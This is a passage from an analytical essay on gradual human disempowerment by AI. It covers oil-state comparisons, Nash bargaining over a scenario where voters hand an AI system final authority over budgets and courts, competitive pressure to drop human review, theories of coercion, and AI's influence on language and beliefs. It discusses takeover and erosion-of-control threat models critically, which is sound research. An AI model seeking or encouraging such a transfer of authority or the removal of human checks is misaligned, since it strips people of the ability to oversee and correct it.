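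Implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. A government that lives on taxes has to keep people healthy and educated enough to earn taxable wages. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Wages give people money to spend, and firms make what people with money want to buy. An ideology that ruins its followers eventually has none left to spread it. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much it harmed people.

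Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but make a shrinking share of the decisions. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways flourishing while they remain marginal in the states they live in. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for example because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

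Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay an income to everyone who has lost their job would move the problem from the economy to the state. People who used to fund the government would now live on its payments, so it would gain leverage over them just as it stopped needing them. Companies can also turn profits into political influence, and that influence into more profits, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Companies and ministries would do all this simply by following ordinary incentives such as competition.

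### The comparison with oil states

Every government so far has needed its people, but some have needed them less than others. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future AI economy to states that depend on oil revenue. They think governments and companies invest in people either because it pays, through taxes or profits, or because people can affect who holds power. A government that gets its revenue from oil has less reason to build schools. If AI does most of the work, governments everywhere could have less reason to invest in their people.

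The name alludes to the "resource curse". As Smith and Waldner summarize in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, many scholars have argued that states with oil are more likely to be autocratic, have weak institutions, suffer civil conflict and grow slowly. But the evidence is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more autocratic.

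Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that some autocrats build welfare states because they fear a revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen.

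So a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may neglect its people, but it doesn't have to. Drago and Laine accept this, but doubt that good government or the threat of revolt would protect people as well with AI as with oil. Few countries are as well governed as Norway, and a ruler with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would have less to fear from a revolt. AI also never runs out, and unlike oil it can replace officials and soldiers. But an oil field stays valuable whatever its owner does, whereas an AI company can lose its customers to a cheaper rival, so competition could pass much of the gain from AI on to ordinary buyers.

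*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should start taxing AI use now, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. It exaggerates the resource curse, though, by counting Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

### How a weak fallback changes a bargain

The mathematician John Nash worked out in 1950 how two rational parties would divide something if they could make a binding agreement. The result depends on each party's *fallback*, which is what it gets if there is no deal. Suppose the public and the owners of AI systems are dividing 100 units of wealth. The public's fallback is d₁ and the owners' is d₂. On Nash's solution, the public gets the amount x that makes this product as large as possible:

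(x − d₁)(100 − x − d₂)

The two brackets are what each side gains by making the deal. Nash proved that no other solution meets a short list of reasonable conditions, such as that nothing goes to waste and that parties in identical positions get identical amounts. Here the product is largest when both sides gain equally, which gives

x = 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

| | Public's fallback | Owners' fallback | Public gets | Owners get |
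|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owners need people's work | 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Only the public's fallback falls | 5 | 10 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| The owners' fallback rises as well | 5 | 80 | 12.5 | 87.5 |

Both sides would sign any of these deals willingly, since each side gets more than its fallback. Nobody has lied or made a threat. But the public gets 60 in the first deal and 12.5 in the last.

Of the 47.5 units the public loses, 12.5 come from the fall in its own fallback and 35 from the improvement in the owners' fallback. People can therefore lose most of their bargaining power just because the owners no longer need them.

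If the economy grows, they might not even notice. With 1,000 units to divide and fallbacks of 50 and 800, the public gets 125. This would be relative disempowerment, because the public gets about twice the 60 it started with but only an eighth of the total.

Suppose the companies that own the AI systems offer every adult a guaranteed income, on condition that parliament gives an AI system final authority over the budget and the courts. While employers still need people, voters can refuse and live on their wages. Once hardly anyone earns a wage, refusing may mean living on savings until they run out. Most voters might then accept the offer with relief.

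Nash assumed that the parties keep to their agreement. Courts normally enforce agreements, but in this deal the public has given up control of the courts. If the companies later reopen the negotiation, the fallbacks might be 0 for the public and 95 for the companies, and the formula would give the public 2.5. A benevolent system might keep paying the full income for centuries, but people would depend on its benevolence because they could no longer enforce the deal.

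### Labour's position in 2026

American workers receive a smaller share of what they produce than at any time since official records began in 1947. Pay and benefits made up 52.8% of the output of businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that, as a share of gross domestic income, they fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income.

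AI probably did not cause most of this. The Bureau's figure was 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it was already mostly between 54% and 57% by the 2010s, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Profits have also risen in industries that have little to do with AI. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) finds that between 2019 and mid-2026 profits rose by 590% in fossil fuels, compared with 270% in the information industry.

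US data do not show the fall in working hours or the unusually fast growth in output per hour that one would expect if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that total hours rose by 0.2% over the year to mid-2026. Output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947.

Some evidence suggests that AI has reduced the hiring of young people. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that between late 2022 and July 2025, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no unusual disruption in the labour market as a whole over roughly the same period. Both findings could be right, because a firm can stop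 recruiting juniors long before it dismisses anyone. But AI systems have become much more capable since then, so we can't infer much from either result about hiring at the end of 2026.

Some unions have won limits on automation. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract stopped studios from requiring them to use AI. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts shut their ports for three days in October 2024. Their next contract, which runs until 2030, bars fully automated equipment.

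These unions succeeded because their employers couldn't manage without them for long. Most workers are in a weaker position, since only 9.9% of American employees belonged to a union in 2024, down from 20.1% in 1983. The dockworkers will also have to win their ban again in 2030. A strike then would hurt employers less if they had machines ready to take over, although the ban makes it harder to prepare such machines.

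### Whether owning capital would preserve power

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (Millidge, 2025) uses the history of the European aristocracy to argue against the idea that people might be able to live well off AI systems without working, as landlords do off their property. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land, then the main form of capital, and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence.

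According to Millidge, the best returns moved from land to factories and railways, and most of the growth came from new businesses that existing owners found hard to identify and buy into. Landowners did not know how much a factory would earn, so they could not charge industrialists a rent that captured all the profit. Owners also tend to know less about a business than its managers do, and Millidge expects this gap to be far wider when the managers are AI systems.

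He adds that losses of ownership compound, just as repeated delegations do. If the original owners lose half of their share with each generation of businesses, after five generations they hold about 3% of what they started with.

This calculation assumes that somebody else can acquire what the owners lose. The aristocrats lost ground to industrialists, whom the law allowed to own factories. One of Millidge's readers pointed out that AI systems currently have no property rights. Another argued that the parallel fails if people learn to make AI systems serve their owners faithfully, because it would be as if every industrialist and factory worker had been devoted to enriching the aristocracy. That seems right, but it makes people's economic power depend on an unsolved technical problem.

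Other readers objected that the aristocrats' heirs are still rich. This doesn't contradict Millidge, who expects people to live better than they do now while losing power.

The distribution of capital matters at least as much in a vote on a handover. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that 42% of Americans own no shares and about a quarter have no wealth or more debts than assets. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which would gain little from automation. People could collectively own every AI system in the country while most voters owned none. A voter who rents and has no savings could not turn down the guaranteed income the way a large shareholder could.

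### Whether people would still find work

Economists since David Ricardo have pointed out that even someone who is worse at everything can usefully trade with someone better. Suppose an AI system with a robot can draft 20 contracts or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or cook two meals. In the time it takes each of them to cook one meal, the system could draft two contracts, but the person could draft only half of one. So it makes sense for the system to draft contracts and the person to cook.

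This works as long as the system's time is scarce. If companies can keep building more systems, the price of an hour of a system's time will fall towards the cost of hardware and electricity. Suppose it falls to £1. The system's meals then cost 10p each, and a person who cooks two an hour can earn at most 20p an hour. Ricardo's argument shows that people could always find something useful to do, but not that it would pay enough to live on.

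Wages could rise for quite a while before human labour is no longer needed. Trammell and Patel argue that as long as some important tasks still need people, workers will be in great demand and their share of income may even grow. That share collapses only once no important task needs them. Wages follow a similar path in a model in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Good wages over the next few years would therefore not refute the thesis, which makes it hard to test.

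People may also keep paying for some work because a human does it. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson is optimistic about the prospects of people who, like him, make content for a living, though he admits this might be wishful thinking. Many parents will probably still want human teachers for their children. But a job gives its holder political leverage only if others badly need the work done. A strike by professional footballers would disappoint millions of people, but the government could carry on as before.

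### Votes, soldiers and revolt

Pensioners are a serious problem for the thesis. Most of them no longer work, so they can't strike, yet rich democracies pay them substantial pensions, in large part because they vote. People without jobs could likewise vote to tax AI companies and pay themselves an income. Their fallback would then be much better than 5, and they wouldn't need to trade away the courts.

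Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a vote has an effect only if officials, judges and police act on the result. In August 1991, a group of Soviet leaders tried to seize power in Moscow and failed, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. An automated army might not refuse. But armies and police forces still consist of people, so anyone who ignored an election now would risk a similar refusal.

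*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic about voting. It argues that free and fair elections already exist alongside great inequalities of wealth and influence, and that democratic oversight does nothing to reverse them. This is overstated, because taxes and benefits reduce income inequality in every rich democracy. But if elections do little to reverse these inequalities even while the economy needs workers, being needed protects people less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

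Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader criticism that gradual scenarios treat technology as the driving force and people as onlookers. In his view, they describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protests, strikes and new laws. They also tend to assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, although China, Europe and the United States regulate it very differently.

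Jedlička's view has some historical support. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. He accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. But the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, and he thinks they may be better at organising. He also expects people to react to what they think is coming, perhaps strongly enough to redirect the technology before it arrives.

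Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate to resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They also warn that a country that holds back may lose ground to those that do not. But they mostly assert that these pressures would overcome resistance, without specifying when or how. Jedlička does not settle the matter either. He says that his list of mechanisms is not a predictive model, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

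His criticism makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make a handover less likely. Strikes work best while employers still need the strikers, so resistance has the best chance if it comes early. If it came late and failed, people would have even less to fall back on.

### Whether a weak position makes agreement involuntary

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti imagined a woman called Daisy who lives in a city in a desert. Nobody stops her from leaving, but she would die crossing the desert. Olsaretti held that Daisy does not stay voluntarily, because she stays only for lack of an acceptable alternative. Someone who accepts a guaranteed income because she would otherwise go hungry is in a similar position.

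Robert Nozick, by contrast, thought that when other people's actions limit someone's options, the remaining choice is involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. On his view, if companies lawfully built better machines and stopped hiring, a person who must take their offer or starve still chooses voluntarily.

Olsaretti's view fits ordinary speech better, since most people would say that Daisy has no real choice. But a choice can be involuntary in Olsaretti's sense and still give valid consent, as the dialysis patient's choice does. Similarly, a driver stuck in a snowstorm who accepts a tow from the only mechanic for miles still owes him the usual price.

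The case changes if the mechanic blocked the road himself, or if the driver had already paid for breakdown cover and the mechanic demands a second payment. In the same way, the companies that offer the guaranteed income may have spent years lobbying against taxes that would have given people an income anyway. They would then be profiting from a weakness they helped to create. Or people may already have a right to a share of the wealth from AI, perhaps under a tax law that the companies refuse to obey. Withholding that share until voters give up the courts would be a threat by the moral baseline, however generous the offer looked. (The law has its own tests for bargains between very unequal parties.)

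If the companies have done neither, people who accept are only unfortunate, and their consent to the income is probably valid. It is less clear what they have agreed to about government. To get the income, the voters give up political control rather than money, which is what the stranded driver gives up for the tow, and they may not want to give up that control at all. A pollster could find out by asking how they would vote if they were to get the income whatever the result.

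## Competitive pressure to automate and coercion without a coercer

Companies that offer voters an income in return for political control can be held responsible for the terms of the deal. But firms, armies and states may also give up human oversight without anyone proposing it, because each fears falling behind rivals that give it up first.

Suppose two banks use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, and staff at both banks check each decision before the customer hears of it. The checks catch unfair refusals and some terrible loans, but they take two days. A bank that drops them can answer within seconds and win customers from the other. The table shows how good each outcome is for the two banks, with the first bank's score first:

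| | Second bank keeps its checks | Second bank automates |
|---|---|---|
| First bank keeps its checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First bank automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second bank keeps its checks, the first gets 4 if it automates and 3 if it doesn't. If the second has automated, the first gets 2 if it automates and 1 if it doesn't. The same is true for the second bank, so each does better by automating whatever the other does. But when both automate, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it had before. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

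Two armies could get into the same position if each requires an officer to approve every strike. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes war "fought at machine speed", and an officer who needs a minute to think is a handicap in such a war. Two states that compete for investment could also get into this position if their inspectors take a year to approve a new factory and an AI system could do it overnight.

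In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) found a similar trap in a model of firms that replace workers with AI. Suppose that replacing a worker saves a firm £20 a day but costs its industry £35 in sales, because the worker has less to spend. In an industry of ten equal firms, the firm that replaces the worker bears only £3.50 of the loss, so it gains £16.50. But if all ten firms do this, each loses £35 in sales and ends up £15 worse off. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would keep the worker. In the model, more competition therefore makes the problem worse, and firms replace workers even though they can all foresee the result.

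### Repetition, monitoring and enforcement

The banks compete every year, so each can punish the other. Suppose each bank keeps its checks until the other drops them, and then automates for good. The first bank to automate gains 1 that year (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If δ is the chance that the competition continues for another year, the expected number of later years is δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the checks is at least as good as dropping them when

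δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

This assumes that each bank finds out at once what the other has done. If finding out takes an extra year, the bank that automates gains 1 in each of two years before it starts to lose, and δ has to be at least 0.71. Finding out might take much longer, because a bank can keep its checkers but give them 400 decisions an hour.

Retaliation also fails if automating first lets one side win permanently, because the other side has no later chance to punish it. Some people in AI companies and governments think superintelligence would allow such a win.

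An enforceable rule doesn't depend on retaliation. In the table, automating gains a bank exactly 1 whatever the other bank does, so a fine of 1.5 would make keeping the checks the better choice in both cases. Neither bank would ever pay the fine, and both would be glad of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly conclude that no voluntary agreement between their firms would hold, and that of the six remedies they compare only a tax on automation fully solves the problem. But firms in their model decide only once, which rules out the punishment that could sustain an agreement between the banks. (Agreed limits on AI development raise further problems, such as how to verify them.)

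### When the game is different

If automating alone paid a bank 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because unchecked loans often go wrong, each bank would prefer to keep its checks as long as the other did. The only obstacle would be distrust, because being the last to automate is so costly that a bank would still automate if it saw more than a one-in-three chance that the other was about to. But unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, an honest conversation might be enough to reassure both banks.

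If automating at both banks led to a disaster that left each with a payoff of 0, a bank that saw the other automate would do better to hold back and accept 1. Competition may also do no harm. Building owners once paid people to operate lifts, and competition to cut costs helped replace those operators with buttons, but few owners or passengers would want to go back.

The risk may also fall mainly on whoever takes it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies race for nine rounds on average. A company that develops unsafely advances 1.5 steps per round instead of 1 and earns more in every round. But each unsafe choice raises the chance that it loses everything it has earned, so even a selfish company has a reason to be careful. The trap is worst when the harm falls on other people, such as customers whose loans a bank wrongly refuses.

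Nobody has measured these payoffs for human oversight of AI. Some evidence suggests that review slows firms down. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 software engineers and managers in which 45% called their capacity to review code the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human ones, but 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey. Even if the figures are right, they show that firms are tempted to drop human review, but not whether firms would prefer everyone to keep it.

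### The erosion of control

Writers on AI risk have described this process for years. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined AI systems pursuing whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or reported crime, until people can no longer steer society. Competition plays a secondary part in his story, in which some states try to slow down but quickly fall behind economically and militarily. He did not expect a clear moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong.

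Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) focuses on competition. In its main story, companies automate their management and increasingly trade with one another, because automated companies make deals faster. People lose track of what these companies are producing, and the companies eventually use up resources people need to survive. Critch stressed that the outcome doesn't depend on any particular company, because if one holds back, others take its place.

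*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this process "erosion of control". Managers who refuse to let AI guide their decisions lose to competitors who let it. AI systems begin by writing emails and end up running departments and supply chains at a pace only more AI can match. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Armies adopt AI too, because a force without it would be outmatched. Replacing human managers comes to seem inevitable, "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority". Alexandr Wang, one of the three authors, wrote in November 2026 that nobody should accept a handover.

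This account explains how a handover could happen without anyone wanting it, but it offers little evidence that, in most markets, firms that keep oversight lose to firms that drop it. Airlines compete fiercely on price but still put two pilots in the cockpit, because regulators require all of them to. Karpf (2026) argues more generally in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that regulation shapes what markets reward, so nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. For the banks, the numbers in the table depend partly on the law.

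### Rivals as a reason

People who build AI say they are in a trap of this kind. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to make a coordinated slowdown possible. The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. It is convenient for a company to believe that it can't stop alone, but people in a real prisoner's dilemma would ask for a rule that binds them, as the signatories do.

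In February 2026, during a dispute with the US military, Amodei also cited a rival's possible choice as a reason democracies might need fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic was refusing to let its models power such weapons, but in the written statement explaining the refusal, he said they "may prove critical" for national defence. According to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said the next day that adversaries may at some point have them, so democracies might need them too. He objected to supplying them now because AI was too unreliable and because nobody had settled who could say no to an army of 10 million drones. Mills counts the remark among the areas where he thinks humans should step back.

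That goes further than the remark itself. Amodei was describing a choice between keeping officers in charge and losing a war, and someone who would automate in that situation may still prefer that neither side automate. His reasoning is also risky because it depends on what adversaries *may* have, and their generals can say the same about the United States. If each side automates as soon as it sees a one-in-three chance that the other will, both may do so even though neither had planned to.

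The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, is the other party to that dispute and the clearest case of an organisation citing a race as a reason to cut human review. In January 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to speed up its use of AI. "Speed wins", he wrote, and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing, certification and permission to operate new systems among the "blockers" he wanted to eliminate, and set up a monthly board that could waive any such requirement not fixed by statute. New models were to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying "we are blowing up" these barriers. The order covered checks made before a system is used, so it didn't remove officers from decisions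 about individual strikes.

A race can lead officials to accept more risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, which took place after Germany had surrendered, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind.

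Even so, governments have some room to choose. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that in June 2026, while the United States still faced foreign rivals, the Trump administration issued two directives that were more cautious about AI, though both aimed to speed up its adoption.

A similar case at Meta is less clear. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and social risks. Product teams had needed approval from human assessors, but would now fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Allyn and Bond name competition from TikTok, OpenAI and others as one of the causes. Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions and was automating only low-risk ones. Decisions about European users were to stay with its Irish headquarters,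 under stricter European law. Meta faces many of the same rivals in Europe, so the law can evidently preserve some oversight despite competition.

### Whether pressure needs a coercer

Some philosophers use *structural coercion* for pressure that leaves people no acceptable alternative even though no single agent threatens them. Others think this isn't coercion. On Robert Nozick's account, coercion requires someone to make a threat, and neither bank threatened the other.

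The banks' choice might still have been involuntary, but not on Nozick's view, which holds that a choice is voluntary if other people limited it only by acting within their rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and all rank the opposite sex in the same order. The top two marry each other. The second woman would have preferred the first man, but he is taken, so she marries the second man, and so on down the list. The last woman can only marry the last man or stay single. Nozick held that she still marries him voluntarily, because the other 50 people had a right to marry whom they liked. He said the same of a worker who must accept a bad job or starve.

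The marriage case is persuasive partly because nobody could owe the last woman a better husband. But society might well owe a worker an income, and could pay it without forcing anyone to marry or employ her. G. A. Cohen raised a more basic objection. If limits that others rightfully impose never make a choice involuntary, then a justly imprisoned murderer isn't forced to stay in prison, which is absurd.

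The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale had taken nearly the opposite view in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). The police will stop a hungry man who tries to take bread from a shop without paying. To get money he must usually work for somebody who has it, on terms that person will accept. Hale concluded that employers coerce workers, with the help of property law, and that workers coerce employers when they withhold labour, though he didn't think all this coercion was wrong. He argued that a state which decides who owns what has already shaped every bargain, so it can't claim to be leaving people alone when it refuses to change the rules.

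This fits the banks well, since the law allows them to lend without human checks and could forbid it. But if nearly every bargain involves coercion, distinguishing a robbery from a sale requires another test.

According to Serena Olsaretti, a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. Daisy stays in her desert city for that reason, so she doesn't stay voluntarily. Wendy can't leave her city because it has an electrified fence around it, but she loves the city and would stay anyway, so she stays voluntarily. This test doesn't require a coercer, but it does require a standard for what is acceptable. Olsaretti thinks, with good reason, that the standard must be objective. Otherwise a millionaire who couldn't bear to fly economy class could say that he had been forced to buy a first-class ticket.

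In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), Cohen asked whether people can be individually free but unfree as a group. In his example, ten people are locked in a room with one key. Any of them could use it to leave, but the door will let only one person out. Each is free to leave because none of the others is trying to, but once one person leaves, the rest can't. Cohen thought workers were in this position because almost any of them could start a small business, but there wasn't room for all of them to.

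Suppose automation leaves 50 jobs for 1,000 translators. A politician can truthfully tell each translator that she might get one of the 50, but not that all of them might. The banks have the opposite problem. Both could keep their checks if they acted together, but either would lose customers by doing so alone. The banks therefore need a way to act together, whereas the translators need more jobs.

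### Domination without a dominator

Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, worry less about threats than about domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere at will. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still dominated, because the master could. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican, holds that only agents, either individuals or groups, can dominate. On his view, a market nobody controls doesn't dominate people, though it may leave them with worse options, as a drought does.

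Others disagree. William Clare Roberts, in *Marx's Inferno* (2017), reads Marx as arguing that markets dominate everyone in them, including factory owners, who must do what prices require or go out of business. Alex Gourevitch has argued that workers who can leave any particular employer, but can't avoid having one, are subject to structural domination.

Pettit's view has the advantage of identifying who must give up power. If nobody holds the power, it is unclear what it would mean to make that power accountable to the people under it. But the structural view explains why the second bank would take little comfort in learning that the first meant no harm. The disagreement matters less once a handover is complete. An AI system with final authority could interfere in people's lives whenever it chose, so even on Pettit's view it would dominate them if it counts as an agent.

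### A firm, a worker and a voter

Imagine that one bank drops its checks because the other has. A loan officer there agrees to a worse-paid job under the system she used to check, because she expects to find nothing else. In a separate vote, a citizen supports giving an AI system command of the country's defences because a neighbouring state has already done so. The accounts give these results:

| | The bank | The loan officer | The voter |
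|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Chooses voluntarily, since its rival may compete | Chooses voluntarily, since the bank may cut her old job | Chooses voluntarily, unless the neighbour threatens an attack |
| Hale | Faces coercion, as all businesses do | Faces coercion, because the bank can lawfully withhold wages | Faces pressure from another state, which property law doesn't explain |
| Olsaretti | Chooses voluntarily if it can live with lower profits | Chooses involuntarily if she has no other decent income | Chooses involuntarily if a no would probably mean conquest |
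| Cohen | Could survive on customers who want human checks, but not every bank could | Might find other work, but not every loan officer could | Can't block the system alone, but could with other voters |
| Pettit | Has no dominator | Has one, if the bank can dismiss her at will | Has none yet, but may get one |
| Structural domination | Must obey the market | Must obey the market and her employer | Must live with rivalry between states |

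Olsaretti's test seems best for deciding whether somebody chose voluntarily, because it depends on what they could have done instead. It also distinguishes the bank from the loan officer, as it should. A bank that loses a tenth of its profits still has an acceptable option, and even if it closes, its shareholders may own parts of twenty other companies. The loan officer, though, may lose her home. Hale's account is more useful for deciding what to change.

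Unlike the other two, the voter can act together with others through an election. A country that votes yes can therefore claim only that it was powerless alone among other countries, not that each citizen was powerless alone.

### Validity and blame

An agreement can be invalid even when nobody is to blame for the pressure behind it, though people often argue as if this were impossible.

The loan officer's new contract is probably valid even if she had no acceptable alternative, for the same reason that a stranded driver owes the mechanic for a tow. Contract law also upholds most bargains made under lawful pressure. The loan officer's contract would probably still be valid if the bank had spent years lobbying against a rule requiring every bank to keep human checks, although the bank would then deserve some blame for her position.

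Consent can also fail when everyone has acted honestly. In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had only a handful. If voters gave an AI system command of their defences because of a similar honest mistake, their consent would be uninformed.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young asked who is responsible when nobody has clearly done wrong. Her example, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), is Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat and can't find another she can afford near her work. The landlords and estate agents she meets follow the rules, and some are kind, but she still risks becoming homeless. Young thought looking for someone to blame was a mistake. She argued that everyone who takes part in the system shares responsibility for changing it, and that people with more power to change it have more responsibility.

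This is fair to a small bank that follows its larger rivals, but too generous to a company whose own decisions set the pace for everyone else. Karpf points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of a race to the bottom, was winning that race when the warning appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. A company that accepts this can't also say that competition left it no choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, so the company could evidently do some things alone.

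Suppose two neighbouring countries each vote to automate their defences because each expects the other to do so. Both votes could be honest and well informed, and nobody need be to blame. But each vote shows only that voters would rather automate than keep officers in charge while their neighbour automates. They might have chosen to keep officers in charge on both sides if anyone had been able to offer that. Their consent is also conditional, because the reason for it disappears if the neighbour puts its officers back in charge. If the automated system has final authority by then, voters can no longer withdraw their consent.

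## Later generations who accept what earlier ones would have refused

Suppose the country in the imagined referendum votes no, and asks the same question sixty years later. Most of the people who voted no have died. One of them had a granddaughter, who is now thirty. She learned to read from an AI teacher, confided in an AI companion as a teenager, and grew up on films and news that AI systems made. She votes yes, as do 70% of voters, which would have horrified her grandmother.

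The granddaughter's vote seems to meet every condition of valid consent. She is competent, and the ballot paper lists exactly which powers the system will get. She has read the arguments against a handover, and nobody has lied to her about the system. She has nothing to fear from a no vote, because human ministers would stay in office and the trains would keep running. She wants a handover and can explain why, and she doesn't think it is inevitable.

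If something is wrong with her consent, it must be in how she came to want a handover.

### Evidence that AI is changing culture

Culture changes because people invent things, pass them on, and keep some rather than others. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarizes the argument Levin Brinkmann and colleagues made in *Machine Culture* (2023): machines now affect all three steps. AI systems invent things, chatbots teach them, and recommendation software influences what people see.

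The usual example of a machine invention is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a game of Go in 2016. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make that move. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) found that groups of people can learn and keep using strategies that a machine discovered, provided the strategies are easy to teach and visibly work. People have a good reason to copy a strategy that wins, and it would be more worrying if they copied AI systems without any reason.

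People do seem to copy ChatGPT's vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, keeping only unscripted conversation. They identified words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, such as "delve", by having OpenAI's models edit texts that people had written. They then estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by tracking other words that ChatGPT does not overuse, but whose frequency had changed in a similar way before its release.

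Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was about 44% higher than expected. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. But by early 2026, "delve" had fallen to 15% below its expected level. By then people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and newer versions of ChatGPT used it less, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was deliberate. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common.

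Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot always used one of two synonyms, for example "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

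Saying "mug" instead of "cup" doesn't commit anyone to anything, and people give up moral convictions much less easily than they change their choice of words. Yakura and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They ask whether ways of thinking could spread in the same way as words, but they didn't test this.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suspect that chatbots and their users reinforce each other's beliefs. A chatbot learns what its users believe and repeats it to them. The users take this as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the next version of the chatbot learns from that confidence.

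In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown quantity. The chatbot gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's belief a weight of λ₂. The group never arrives at the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

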